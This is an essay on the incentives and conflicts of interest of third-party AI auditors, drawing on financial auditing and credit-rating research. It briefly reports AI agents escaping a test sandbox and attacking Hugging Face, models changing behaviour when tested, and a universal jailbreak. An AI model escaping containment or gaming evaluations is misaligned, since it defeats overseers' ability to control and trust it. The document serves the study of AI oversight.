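# Keeping third-party AI auditors honest when the audited company pays them

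## Who audits AI developers, and why their honesty is hard to judge

In third-party AI auditing, an outside organisation examines an AI company's systems or safety practices and reports a conclusion that others, such as governments, business customers, insurers and investors, can rely on. Most of the evidence about how a company trains, tests and guards its models is confidential, and the company has commercial reasons to describe it favourably. In financial auditing, an accountant similarly examines a company's private books and gives the public an opinion on them. This works only if the accountant is honest, and readers cannot judge that from the opinion.

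An AI audit involves three parties. The developer is the company whose AI systems or practices are being audited. The auditor is the outside organisation that assesses them and reports a conclusion; many auditors call themselves evaluators. The oversight body is the public agency or board that relies on audit reports and sets the rules for auditors. The oversight role is still taking shape. California passed laws on auditors in 2026, but no law yet requires the leading developers to undergo outside evaluation, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

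*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's records, technology and claims by a qualified party, who uses the evidence to assure others that the claims are true or that the organisation meets a standard. For example, an auditor might test a developer's claim that its monitoring software covers every internal use of a new model. Few existing assessments meet this definition. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, and an auditor can rule out serious deception by the developer only at the highest. They consider the top two levels not yet technically feasible and recommend the lowest as a starting point for the industry.

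### Who knows what

The developer knows more about its model than the auditor does, since it holds the training records, the internal test results and the model itself. The auditor knows only what the developer shows it and what its own tests find. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk. Anthropic supplied all the confidential evidence that METR listed for its review: internal documents, written answers to METR's questions, and interviews with key employees.

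The oversight body knows least, because the developer has usually removed sensitive material from the report it reads. In November 2026 METR published an investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and estimated that progress was roughly twice as fast as before. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most shaped METR's conclusions about risk. Readers of the report therefore have to trust METR for part of the reasoning.

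Economists classify the losses from such gaps by whether the hidden thing comes before or after the deal. Adverse selection arises when one side cannot tell good candidates from bad ones before choosing, and so picks or keeps the worse ones. If an oversight body accepts reports from any auditor, developers can take their business to the lenient ones until the strict ones close. Brundage and colleagues point out that the same problem exists among developers, since a careless company can make the same safety claims as a careful one at lower cost. Moral hazard arises when one side cannot see how the other behaves after the deal. For example, an auditor might promise two hundred hours of testing, do fifty, and write the report it would have written anyway.

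Collusion is an open or tacit understanding that the auditor will report more favourably than its findings warrant in return for something of value. For example, an auditor might leave a failed test out of its report, and the developer might invite it back for the next model. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California Assembly who wrote auditing legislation, described what she hears from evaluators: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back ...". Her account is second-hand and names nobody. It shows that some auditors feel this pressure, but not how many have given in to it.

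An honest auditor reports what it finds regardless of the reward, while a dishonest one reports falsely when doing so is rewarded. The oversight body can't tell which kind it is dealing with from a wrong report alone, because honest auditors also produce wrong reports.

### Three ways for a report to be wrong

An auditor might report no sign that a model undermines its developer's controls, only for someone to discover a year later that the model had been doing so all along. The report would have read the same whether the auditor lied, lacked the skill to find the problem, or never received the records from the developer that would have revealed it.

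Even the best auditors may lack the skill to do the job well, because the science of testing AI systems is young. Results from one test setting are often a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere, researchers told NPR, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested and may change their behaviour to pass. Investigators can also be overstretched. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated that summer, spending six days on site in all. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output was often wrong, overconfident or short of key details, as one of the three later wrote. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites these admissions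 as a reason to doubt the study's completeness. The investigators volunteered them, however, which is also evidence of the team's honesty.

Lack of access is easier to document. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days to examine the Astra model before its release, but gave it four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum conditions for outside evaluations, evaluators often need 20 business days or more. Government evaluators get little better access. Britain's AI Security Institute, a state body that tests frontier models, found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a way around all its safeguards, after six hours of expert effort. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government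 evals* (2026).

Sometimes an auditor has enough time and access to the model but tests at the wrong stage of development. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the auditing organisation Apollo Research argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. In that case, an auditor could have run every such test properly and honestly reported finding no problems.

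An example with invented numbers shows why an oversight body can't tell from a missed flaw alone whether an auditor was dishonest. In 100 audits, each by a different auditor, every system contains the same serious flaw. Ten auditors are dishonest and report no flaw. Of the 90 honest ones, 20 never receive the records that would reveal it, 10 have the records but miss it, and 60 report it. The oversight body therefore receives 40 clean reports, only 10 of them from dishonest auditors. Punishing every auditor whose clean report later proved wrong would punish three honest auditors for each dishonest one, while punishing none would let auditors lie without penalty.

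The remedies also differ. Penalties for lying don't help an auditor who never saw the evidence, and a right to see more documents won't help if the auditor intends to ignore them. Disclosure helps readers distinguish some of these cases. SecureBio stated how many days it had, so readers can discount its findings accordingly. But disclosure doesn't help them tell an incompetent auditor from a dishonest one, since both will describe their methods as sound.

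The causes can also overlap. An auditor that wants to please a developer can accept a narrow scope, a short deadline and a hand-picked list of interviewees, then report accurately on the little it saw. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a nonprofit, told NPR that the companies hold all the bargaining power and can almost dictate terms, so much depends on which terms an auditor has the dignity to refuse. Outsiders can't tell whether an auditor accepted poor access because it had little bargaining power or because it wanted to do the developer a favour.

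### The auditors at the end of 2026

Few organisations do this work, and most of the specialists are small. The best known is METR, which Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI, started in 2022. It had 20 employees when TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* profiled it in 2024, and Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* gives a more recent figure of around 35. In August 2026 METR announced commitments of about $71 million, raised over six months, so money is no longer the main constraint. Barnes has said that talent is in short supply, and METR has advertised salaries of up to $503,000. It competes for staff with the companies it assesses. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, notes that developers often make lucrative offers to people with the right mix of technical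 and governance knowledge.

METR is funded by donations. It says it has taken no funding from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers, but it uses large amounts of free credits for AI companies' models. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* says METR gets these credits in exchange for helping to test the models. METR has disclosed that the free use and its access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with developers. It has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it has an office in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, builds on these disclosures to argue that METR is neither independent enough nor large enough to check Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has there.

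The point about authority holds even if METR is honest. The point about ties establishes only a motive, not that METR acted on it. METR's published work includes exercises in which its staff found new vulnerabilities in the internal monitoring systems of both Anthropic and OpenAI, which an auditor bent on flattering those companies would be unlikely to publish. But outsiders can't tell how many unwelcome findings an auditor has left out.

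Transluce, another nonprofit, differs in allowing developers to pay it for evaluations, although it had carried out no paid ones when it last updated its policy. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that in 2025, 32% of its revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. So although the firms gave nothing, more than a third of Transluce's income came from people whose wealth may depend on companies it could be asked to judge. Apollo Research specialises in evaluating whether models covertly work against their developers.

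Commercial firms have entered the field more recently. Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting company, to evaluate its models through Accenture's AI business, Faculty. When Anthropic announced this arrangement, it said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic, under which it promotes Anthropic's tools to companies. Goodfire, which sells a platform for analysing the inner workings of models, now has an assessment contract with OpenAI. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

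The rest are government institutes: Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which both test models before release. They don't need a developer's money, but they do need its cooperation, as the GPT-5.5 case showed. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), founded by *Frontier AI Auditing*'s lead author, promotes auditing and works on standards for it but doesn't conduct audits.

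Brundage and colleagues found that auditors and developers typically work under individually negotiated, confidential contracts whose terms regulators and the public rarely see. An oversight body that receives two reports may therefore be unable to tell that one auditor had six weeks and the other four days, or that one of them needed permission to publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight* describes a contract, seen by Reuters, that bars the auditor from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. According to Stan Ventures' summary of its terms, OpenAI compensates its outside assessors with money or subsidised computing and says that it never ties payment to the results. That assurance covers the fee for the current job, but the auditor may still hope to be hired again.

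### The pledges of autumn 2026

For most of its short history, AI auditing drew little attention. The Hugging Face attack and a run of similar incidents changed that within weeks. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay that called for slower development of the most advanced models and committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but this makes the arrangement sound more independent than it is, because a bank does not choose its supervisors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September. On 29 September executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a voluntary accord at the White House that includes a promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". CNBC's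 *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) observed that it was still undecided who would fund the auditors, what they would see and to whom they would report.

Publication was the first of these questions to cause a dispute. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish key findings without editorial control by the company. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said that it sought no approval rights over the full text of reports. Protecting trade secrets can conflict with reporting risks, because the details a developer most wants to protect can also bear on how dangerous a model is.

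Anthropic was the first to reach an agreement, announcing on 15 October that six METR staff members had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk teams, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of auditor. SecureBio, on the lowest tier, reviews one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Auditors on the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. METR is the only auditor on the top tier. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can demand redactions in narrow categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

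Anthropic's announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), names independence as a requirement, which rules out holding equity in the company under evaluation. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the requirement also covers financial and operational independence. Accenture fits it poorly because it takes a fee from Anthropic and has a stake in selling Anthropic's products.

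OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four assessors. Apollo will place six people inside the company for four months to examine whether models could covertly subvert their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended. Goodfire will analyse model internals, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is closer to contract research than to an audit.

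Critics said these terms fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told WXPR that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

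Apollo's terms are the most fully public, and they show that a developer can control evidence in detail without changing the auditor's conclusions. UA.News reports in *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* that OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names, and that OpenAI may withhold material on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, which gives outside readers at least some idea of what is missing.

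Both companies chose their own auditors. Apollo's placement is a four-month pilot, and OpenAI can read Apollo's findings before deciding whether to offer another placement.

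## Working out what an auditor gains from a favourable report

An oversight body can estimate how much an auditor would gain by being dishonest, even though it can't see whether the auditor is honest. That gain is the difference between what the auditor can expect after a favourable report and after a critical one. It includes the full value of a consulting contract that the developer would cancel after a critical report, but none of the audit fee if the developer pays that whatever the report concludes, even if the fee is much larger.

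The table shows the calculation for an imaginary auditor, with invented figures in thousands of dollars. The auditor will make $500,000 from later audits if the developer keeps it on. It guesses that the chance of being kept on is 90% after a favourable report and 50% after a critical one, and has made similar guesses about its consulting work and its free use of the developer's models.

| What the auditor receives | Expected value after a favourable report | Expected value after a critical report | Difference |
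|---|---|---|---|
| Fee for this audit | 800 | 800 | 0 |
| Profit on later audits | 450 | 250 | 200 |
| Profit on other services | 1,200 | 900 | 300 |
| Free use of models | 475 | 375 | 100 |
| Total | 2,925 | 2,325 | 600 |

The auditor stands to gain $600,000 from a favourable report, and none of it comes from the audit fee. Any secret payment would also count as a gain, as would any job the developer might offer the lead auditor, although the job would benefit one person and not the firm. An oversight body could find most of the amounts by demanding contracts and accounts. The probabilities are harder to estimate because they depend on how the auditor thinks the developer would react to criticism.

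### Repeat fees and other services

The economist Linda DeAngelo explained in *Auditor Independence, 'Low Balling', and Disclosure Regulation* (1981) why future fees can bias an auditor's judgement. An auditor has to spend time and money learning a new client's systems. It can then do the next audit more cheaply than any rival, so it can charge somewhat more than its costs without losing the client. Bidders for the first audit know this and compete by offering to do it at a loss, a practice known as low-balling.

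Suppose the first audit costs the imaginary auditor $1.3 million, of which $300,000 goes on learning the developer's systems. Each later audit costs it $1 million and brings in $1.1 million, so five later audits yield the $500,000 behind the table. Ignoring interest, competition pushes the first fee down to the point where the auditor just breaks even over all six audits:

first fee = cost of first audit − profit expected on later audits = $1.3 million − $0.5 million = $0.8 million

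After the first audit, the auditor has lost $500,000 and needs the developer to rehire it. The danger is that the developer can take away the auditor's future profit by switching auditors. DeAngelo pointed out that the discount itself does not compromise the auditor, since that money is gone whatever the auditor reports. Banning cheap first audits would therefore not address the problem.

In a companion paper of the same year, *Auditor Size and Audit Quality*, DeAngelo argued that an auditor's other clients give it a reason to report honestly, because it could lose its profits from all of them if it is caught covering up for one client. With 20 clients as profitable as this one, the imaginary auditor would be risking up to $9.5 million to protect $500,000. This safeguard is currently weak in AI auditing because there are only a handful of leading developers, so no specialist can have many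 clients of that size. It also works only if the other clients would leave a discredited auditor, and they have little reason to unless insurers, investors or governments stop accepting its reports.

Other services can be worth more to an auditor than the audit. In 2000 Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal the following year, paid its auditor Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. Accenture is in a similar position with Anthropic, because its business promoting Anthropic's tools could become worth more than its evaluation fees.

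### Access, jobs and equity

An auditor that takes no fees can still depend on developers for the access it needs to produce a report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) relied on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. Any of the four could withdraw without the public learning of it until it approved the use of its confidential information. METR offered this option because it needs good working relationships with the companies, and it acknowledged that the same need affected smaller decisions, such as how hard to contest redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusions.

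METR stands by those conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the final report. A careful author would also leave out a weak and marginal claim anyway. But METR has disclosed that its need for access affected how it did the work, which is stronger evidence than an outsider's suspicion. An oversight body should therefore count access as a gain even when the company doesn't pay the auditor.

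Sometimes the prospect of more access is explicit. Reuters reports that Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio wider access and publication rights once its current review is finished. This may be proper, since a company has good reason to try out a new reviewer before trusting it with more. But SecureBio is writing its review knowing that Anthropic will then decide whether to expand its role.

Personal gains are harder to find in an organisation's accounts. One such gain is a future job at the audited company, and there is some evidence on its effect from credit analysts, who judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia, 2016) found that analysts who later went to work for a company they had rated tended to inflate its ratings before they moved. But the hope of a job can also encourage good work. *The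 Job Rating Game* (Elisabeth Kempf, 2020) found that more accurate analysts at Moody's, a large rating agency, were more likely to leave for investment banks. A developer looking for skilled staff might similarly hire the evaluator who found the most flaws. The risk of a biased report is greatest when an auditor is already in talks with a particular developer. Brundage and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period for people moving in either direction between audit roles and the industry.

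Equity is easier to deal with. An auditor who owns shares in a developer loses money if its report lowers their price, and a rule like Anthropic's, which bars evaluators from owning its shares, removes that conflict. Donations from shareholders create the same conflict less directly. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR has since stopped accepting such gifts. If Transluce had done the same in 2025, its accounts show that it would have lost more than a third of its revenue.

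### A bargain between auditor and developer

None of the gains described so far requires the auditor and the company to agree on anything. Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) analyses what happens when they do. The model has a principal, an agent who does the work, and a supervisor whom the principal pays to watch the agent. The supervisor sometimes obtains hard evidence about the agent, and can hide this evidence but not forge it. Hiding it benefits the agent, who can therefore offer the supervisor a reward for silence. Tirole called this private agreement a side contract.

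In an AI audit the oversight body is the principal, the developer is the agent and the auditor is the supervisor. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an auditor has found a serious flaw. A clean report would let the developer launch its model three months earlier and earn an extra $10 million. The auditor would receive $1 million more for reporting the flaw than for hiding it, perhaps because the oversight body pays a bonus for confirmed findings. Any secret payment between $1 million and $10 million then leaves both of them better off than an honest report would. In general a side contract is worth making whenever

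developer's gain from concealment > auditor's loss from concealment

The oversight body can therefore prevent the bargain by raising the auditor's loss or lowering the developer's gain. It could raise the auditor's loss by paying the auditor $10 million for a confirmed flaw. It could lower the developer's gain by allowing a launch to go ahead on time while a minor flaw is repaired, because the developer would then lose less from an unfavourable report. Tirole showed that the principal can confine itself to collusion-proof rules, under which the supervisor and the agent gain nothing by agreeing on a false report. Such rules require the principal to pay the supervisor more or give the agent weaker incentives.

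No court would enforce an agreement to hide a safety flaw, but Tirole assumed that the parties would keep their word. That assumption is most plausible when they expect to deal with each other again. The company can then reward the auditor's silence by renewing its contract the next year. An investigator looking only for bribes would miss this, because the renewal would look the same if the auditor had earned it by good work.

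### Bias without a bargain

An auditor can also favour its client without intending to. Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore argued in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002) that most bad audits come from unconscious bias rather than corruption. People who have a stake in a conclusion weigh the evidence for it more generously and sincerely believe the conclusion they reach.

In one experiment, 139 auditors who worked full time for one of the big accounting firms each read five ambiguous accounting cases and judged whether the company's treatment complied with accounting rules. The researchers asked half of them to imagine that the company had hired them, and the other half to imagine that they worked for a different company doing business with it. Those who imagined working for the company were on average 30% more likely to find that its accounts complied, even though the relationship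 was imaginary and they had no fee, client or future contract to protect.

The experiment measured judgements on paper, without the review by colleagues and the risk of lawsuits that real audits involve. But real auditors also have actual clients, often for many years, and the authors expected the distortion to be larger in real audits.

Bazerman and his co-authors thought bias was worst where the evidence was ambiguous and where auditors endorsed or rejected someone else's judgement instead of forming their own. Both conditions are common in AI auditing. The science of testing models leaves much to interpretation, and several of METR's published assessments are reviews of risk reports that Anthropic wrote first. An auditor who starts from the developer's argument has to decide how weak a step must be before objecting to it, and a small shift in that standard can change the conclusion.

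Penalties for lying have little effect on an auditor who believes what it has written. Removing an auditor's gain from a favourable report works both on auditors who lie and on those who believe their own reports, which is one reason it matters who chooses and pays them. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, changing how factories' pollution auditors were chosen, paid and checked made their reports more truthful.

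### The record in credit ratings

Credit rating is the best-documented case of a company paying for a judgement on itself. A rating agency grades a bond, a form of tradable debt, by how likely the borrower is to repay. The large agencies charge the borrower, and investors rely on the grade.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (2012), by Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro, models how ratings can go wrong when the issuer pays for them. The agency privately receives a good or bad signal about an investment, and the signal is right more often than not. It then shows the issuer the rating it proposes to give. The issuer pays only if it wants the rating published, so it can keep an unfavourable one unpublished. Some investors allow for the agency's incentives, while others take ratings at face value. If the agency gives a good rating despite a bad signal and the investment then fails, investors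 discover that the rating was inflated and the agency loses future business.

An agency with a bad signal therefore compares the fee with its expected loss. It inflates the rating when

fee > chance of exposure × value of its reputation

Suppose a credit rating agency can earn a $1 million fee by inflating a rating, but would lose a reputation worth $20 million if exposed. If the chance of exposure is 10%, the expected loss is $2 million and the agency reports honestly. If the chance falls to 3%, the expected loss is $600,000 and the agency gains by inflating the rating. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro concluded that agencies are more likely to inflate ratings in booms, when few investments fail and more investors are trusting. Trusting investors make a good rating more valuable to the issuer, which raises the fee the agency can charge.

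This fits what happened before the 2008 financial crisis. According to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011), Moody's gave its top grade to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007, and 83% of those given that grade in 2006 were later downgraded. But this record alone doesn't prove that fees were to blame. The rating agencies also relied on models that badly underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide, and an honest agency using those models would have been wrong too.

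A change in how one credit rating agency charged gives cleaner evidence. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, while its rival Standard & Poor's went on charging investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, 2012) compares the ratings both agencies gave to nearly 800 bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings on average. After Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. Its ratings rose only for bonds that promised higher fees or had weaker credit, where it had the most reason to please issuers.

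Because both agencies rated the same bonds, a general improvement in borrowers' finances can't explain the change. The comparison shows that ratings went up when issuers began to pay, but it doesn't show that they became less accurate, because Standard & Poor's might have been too harsh before. *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (2013), by Jess Cornaggia and Kimberly Cornaggia, compared the accuracy of Moody's with that of Rapid Ratings, an agency that charges investors, and found that Rapid Ratings gave earlier warning of defaults.

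In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy researcher Keller Scholl applies this history to proposals for government-licensed AI auditors. He points out that the rating agencies also had government recognition, and that a bank that disliked a rating could go to a more compliant agency. An agency that refused the work would lose market share immediately, while any penalty for poor work would come years later and be too small to threaten its survival.

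The analogy with bond ratings is imperfect, but the main difference makes the problem worse for AI. Thousands of bonds come due every year, and each default tests a rating in public. A clean report on an AI system may never be tested this way, because the harm the auditor missed might be rare or might never be traced to the system. The chance of exposure in the model is therefore lower for AI auditors.

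### Audits of platforms and hiring software

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to commission an independent audit every year at their own expense. The Act limits several of the things an auditor could gain from a favourable report. Auditors may not accept a fee that depends on the result. They may not have sold the platform other services related to the subject of the audit in the preceding 12 months, and must promise not to do so in the following 12. After ten consecutive years, the platform has to find another auditor. But the platform still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor in its first year can hope for up to nine more annual fees.

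*Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Petros Terzis, Michael Veale and Noëlle Gaumann, 2024) studied these rules and a similar British law, and predicted that large accounting and consulting firms would win much of the work. These firms sell many other services and tend to standardise their methods. The paper warned that tight deadlines and layers of subcontracting could reduce ambitious audits to routine ones. It came out before the first audit reports were published in late 2024, so it could not test its predictions against them. Several of those reports concluded that a platform had failed to meet particular duties, which shows that auditors chosen and paid by platforms will report some failures. It is unknown whether they left out more serious ones, because nobody has repeated their work.

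New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that employers use to screen job applicants. Employers must have an independent auditor test the software each year for racial and gender bias and publish a summary of the results. They must also post notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The investigators found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13.

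The results in those few reports were very good. They are usually measured by the impact ratio, the rate at which the software selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If it passes 40% of women and 50% of men, the ratio for women is 0.8. American employment lawyers treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, and nearly all the published ratios were above it. The software may have been fair. But the law lets employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies to their software, so an employer with a bad result could conclude that it doesn't and publish nothing. The issuers in Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro's model do much the same when they decline to buy a poor rating. The published audits could therefore give the public a false picture even if every one of them were honest.

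Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024) and concluded that New York's law had failed to create an effective system of audits. Auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and software vendors, and people in the field disagreed about who counted as an independent auditor. These problems concern scope and access more than false reporting, so New York's experience is weak evidence that payment corrupts auditors. It does show that a client has little need to corrupt auditors when it controls what they see and what the public reads.

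HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, hired the consulting company ORCAA to audit its algorithms. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites the conflicting accounts of that audit as an example of how a company can distort a consultant's work by controlling its publication.

### Reputation as a counterweight

The usual reply is that an auditor sells credibility, so a false report puts its whole business at risk. Research on financial auditing gives this some support. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (2002), by Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam, examined more than a thousand American companies in financial distress. An auditor that doubts whether such a company will survive the year is supposed to say so in its opinion, and clients hate this. If consulting fees bought silence, auditors who earned more from them should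 have issued fewer warnings. The researchers found no such relationship, and thought that fear of lawsuits and lost reputation outweighed the fees.

Arthur Andersen's collapse shows that a loss of reputation can destroy an auditor, but also that this risk doesn't always make it strict. Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms, and it all but disappeared in 2002 when its clients left after Enron's failure and a criminal charge over shredded documents. Enron's $52 million in fees had been well under 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion, so by DeAngelo's reasoning Andersen had a strong incentive to be strict. One likely explanation is that the Houston partners who handled Enron's account made the decision, rather than the firm as a whole. Enron was a very large client for them, and their careers depended on keeping it. An oversight body should therefore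 work out what the individuals who sign a favourable report gain from it, as well as what their employer gains.

Reputation protects the public only when readers eventually learn that a report was wrong. Shareholders found out about Enron within months. A wrong report from an AI auditor might come to light only through a serious accident, a leak or a second investigation with the same access.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

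The best counter-example in AI auditing is METR's work on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its AI development more closely. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached that point, and it invited METR to examine the claim.

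METR spent about 11 weeks on the work. According to its own description, which Mowshowitz quotes, it had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, staff surveys and around 15 interviews with key employees. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive subjects, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information. METR then gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, from which the company could redact anything it liked. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's only recourse was to disclose the redactions and say whether a conclusion depended on the missing material.

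METR still published two unwelcome conclusions on 5 November, when Anthropic was preparing to sell its shares to the public. It estimated that progress had doubled in speed. The estimate covered only well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised by a true multiple of 1.3 or 3. It also concluded that the public version of the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

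METR had also criticised Anthropic before. In May 2026 it reviewed the equivalent section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and questions that were too coarse. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR the widest access of any outside evaluator. Since METR did not lose access after a critical report in this case, an oversight body might reasonably lower its estimate of how much METR stands to lose by criticising Anthropic. It should be cautious in doing so, because by then Anthropic had publicly promised to admit outside evaluators and would have found it embarrassing to drop the best-known one.

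The findings may also not have been very unwelcome to Anthropic. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. News that a company's products are improving twice as fast as before can please investors even as it alarms safety researchers. The criticism of the August report is better evidence of independence, because it is hard to see what Anthropic gained from it. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up, but he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

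A criticism that does more damage to the developer is stronger evidence that the auditor is honest, because dishonest auditors are less likely to publish it. In an invented example, an oversight body thinks an auditor is equally likely to be honest or dishonest. Honest auditors publish a damaging criticism in 60% of audits, and dishonest ones do so in 20%, to seem honest. After one damaging criticism, the probability that the auditor is honest rises from 50% to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. If the criticism were mild enough that dishonest auditors published it in 50% of audits, and honest ones still did so in 60%, the probability would rise only to about 55%.

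Donors paid for METR's work, but Anthropic contributed free use of its models and the time of the two employees METR considered best informed on the subject. The donors could also bias the work, since people who give money because they fear AI may prefer alarming results. There is some evidence against that here. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that one of its researchers had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

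The case shows that an auditor can publish serious criticism of a developer that controls its access and redactions. It can't show how often auditors do so, because softened reports and abandoned projects leave no public trace. It is also weak evidence about auditors who depend on developers' fees, because METR had no fee to lose. Accenture does have a fee to lose, so a comparably critical report on Anthropic from Accenture would be much better evidence about such auditors.

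## Deciding who may audit

METR's criticisms of Anthropic are useful evidence about METR, but they took more than a year to accumulate. An oversight body usually has to decide whose reports it will accept before it has any such evidence. Honest and dishonest auditors look much the same on an application form. Developers may be better able to tell them apart, because they negotiate with auditors, watch them work and hear about them from other companies.

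### When developers know more than the oversight body

An example with invented numbers shows how much damage this difference in knowledge can do. Of 1,000 AI systems to audit, 200 have a serious fault. Nine in ten auditors are honest, and each auditor handles the same number of systems. Honest auditors catch 80% of faults and never report a fault in a sound system, while dishonest auditors pass every system.

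Suppose first that chance decides which auditor examines which system.

1. Honest auditors examine 90% of the 200 faulty systems, or 180. They catch 144 and miss 36.
2. Dishonest auditors examine the other 20 faulty systems and pass them all.
3. All 800 sound systems pass, whoever examines them.
4. In total 856 systems pass, and 36 + 20 = 56 of them are faulty. The faulty share is 56 ÷ 856, or about 6.5%.

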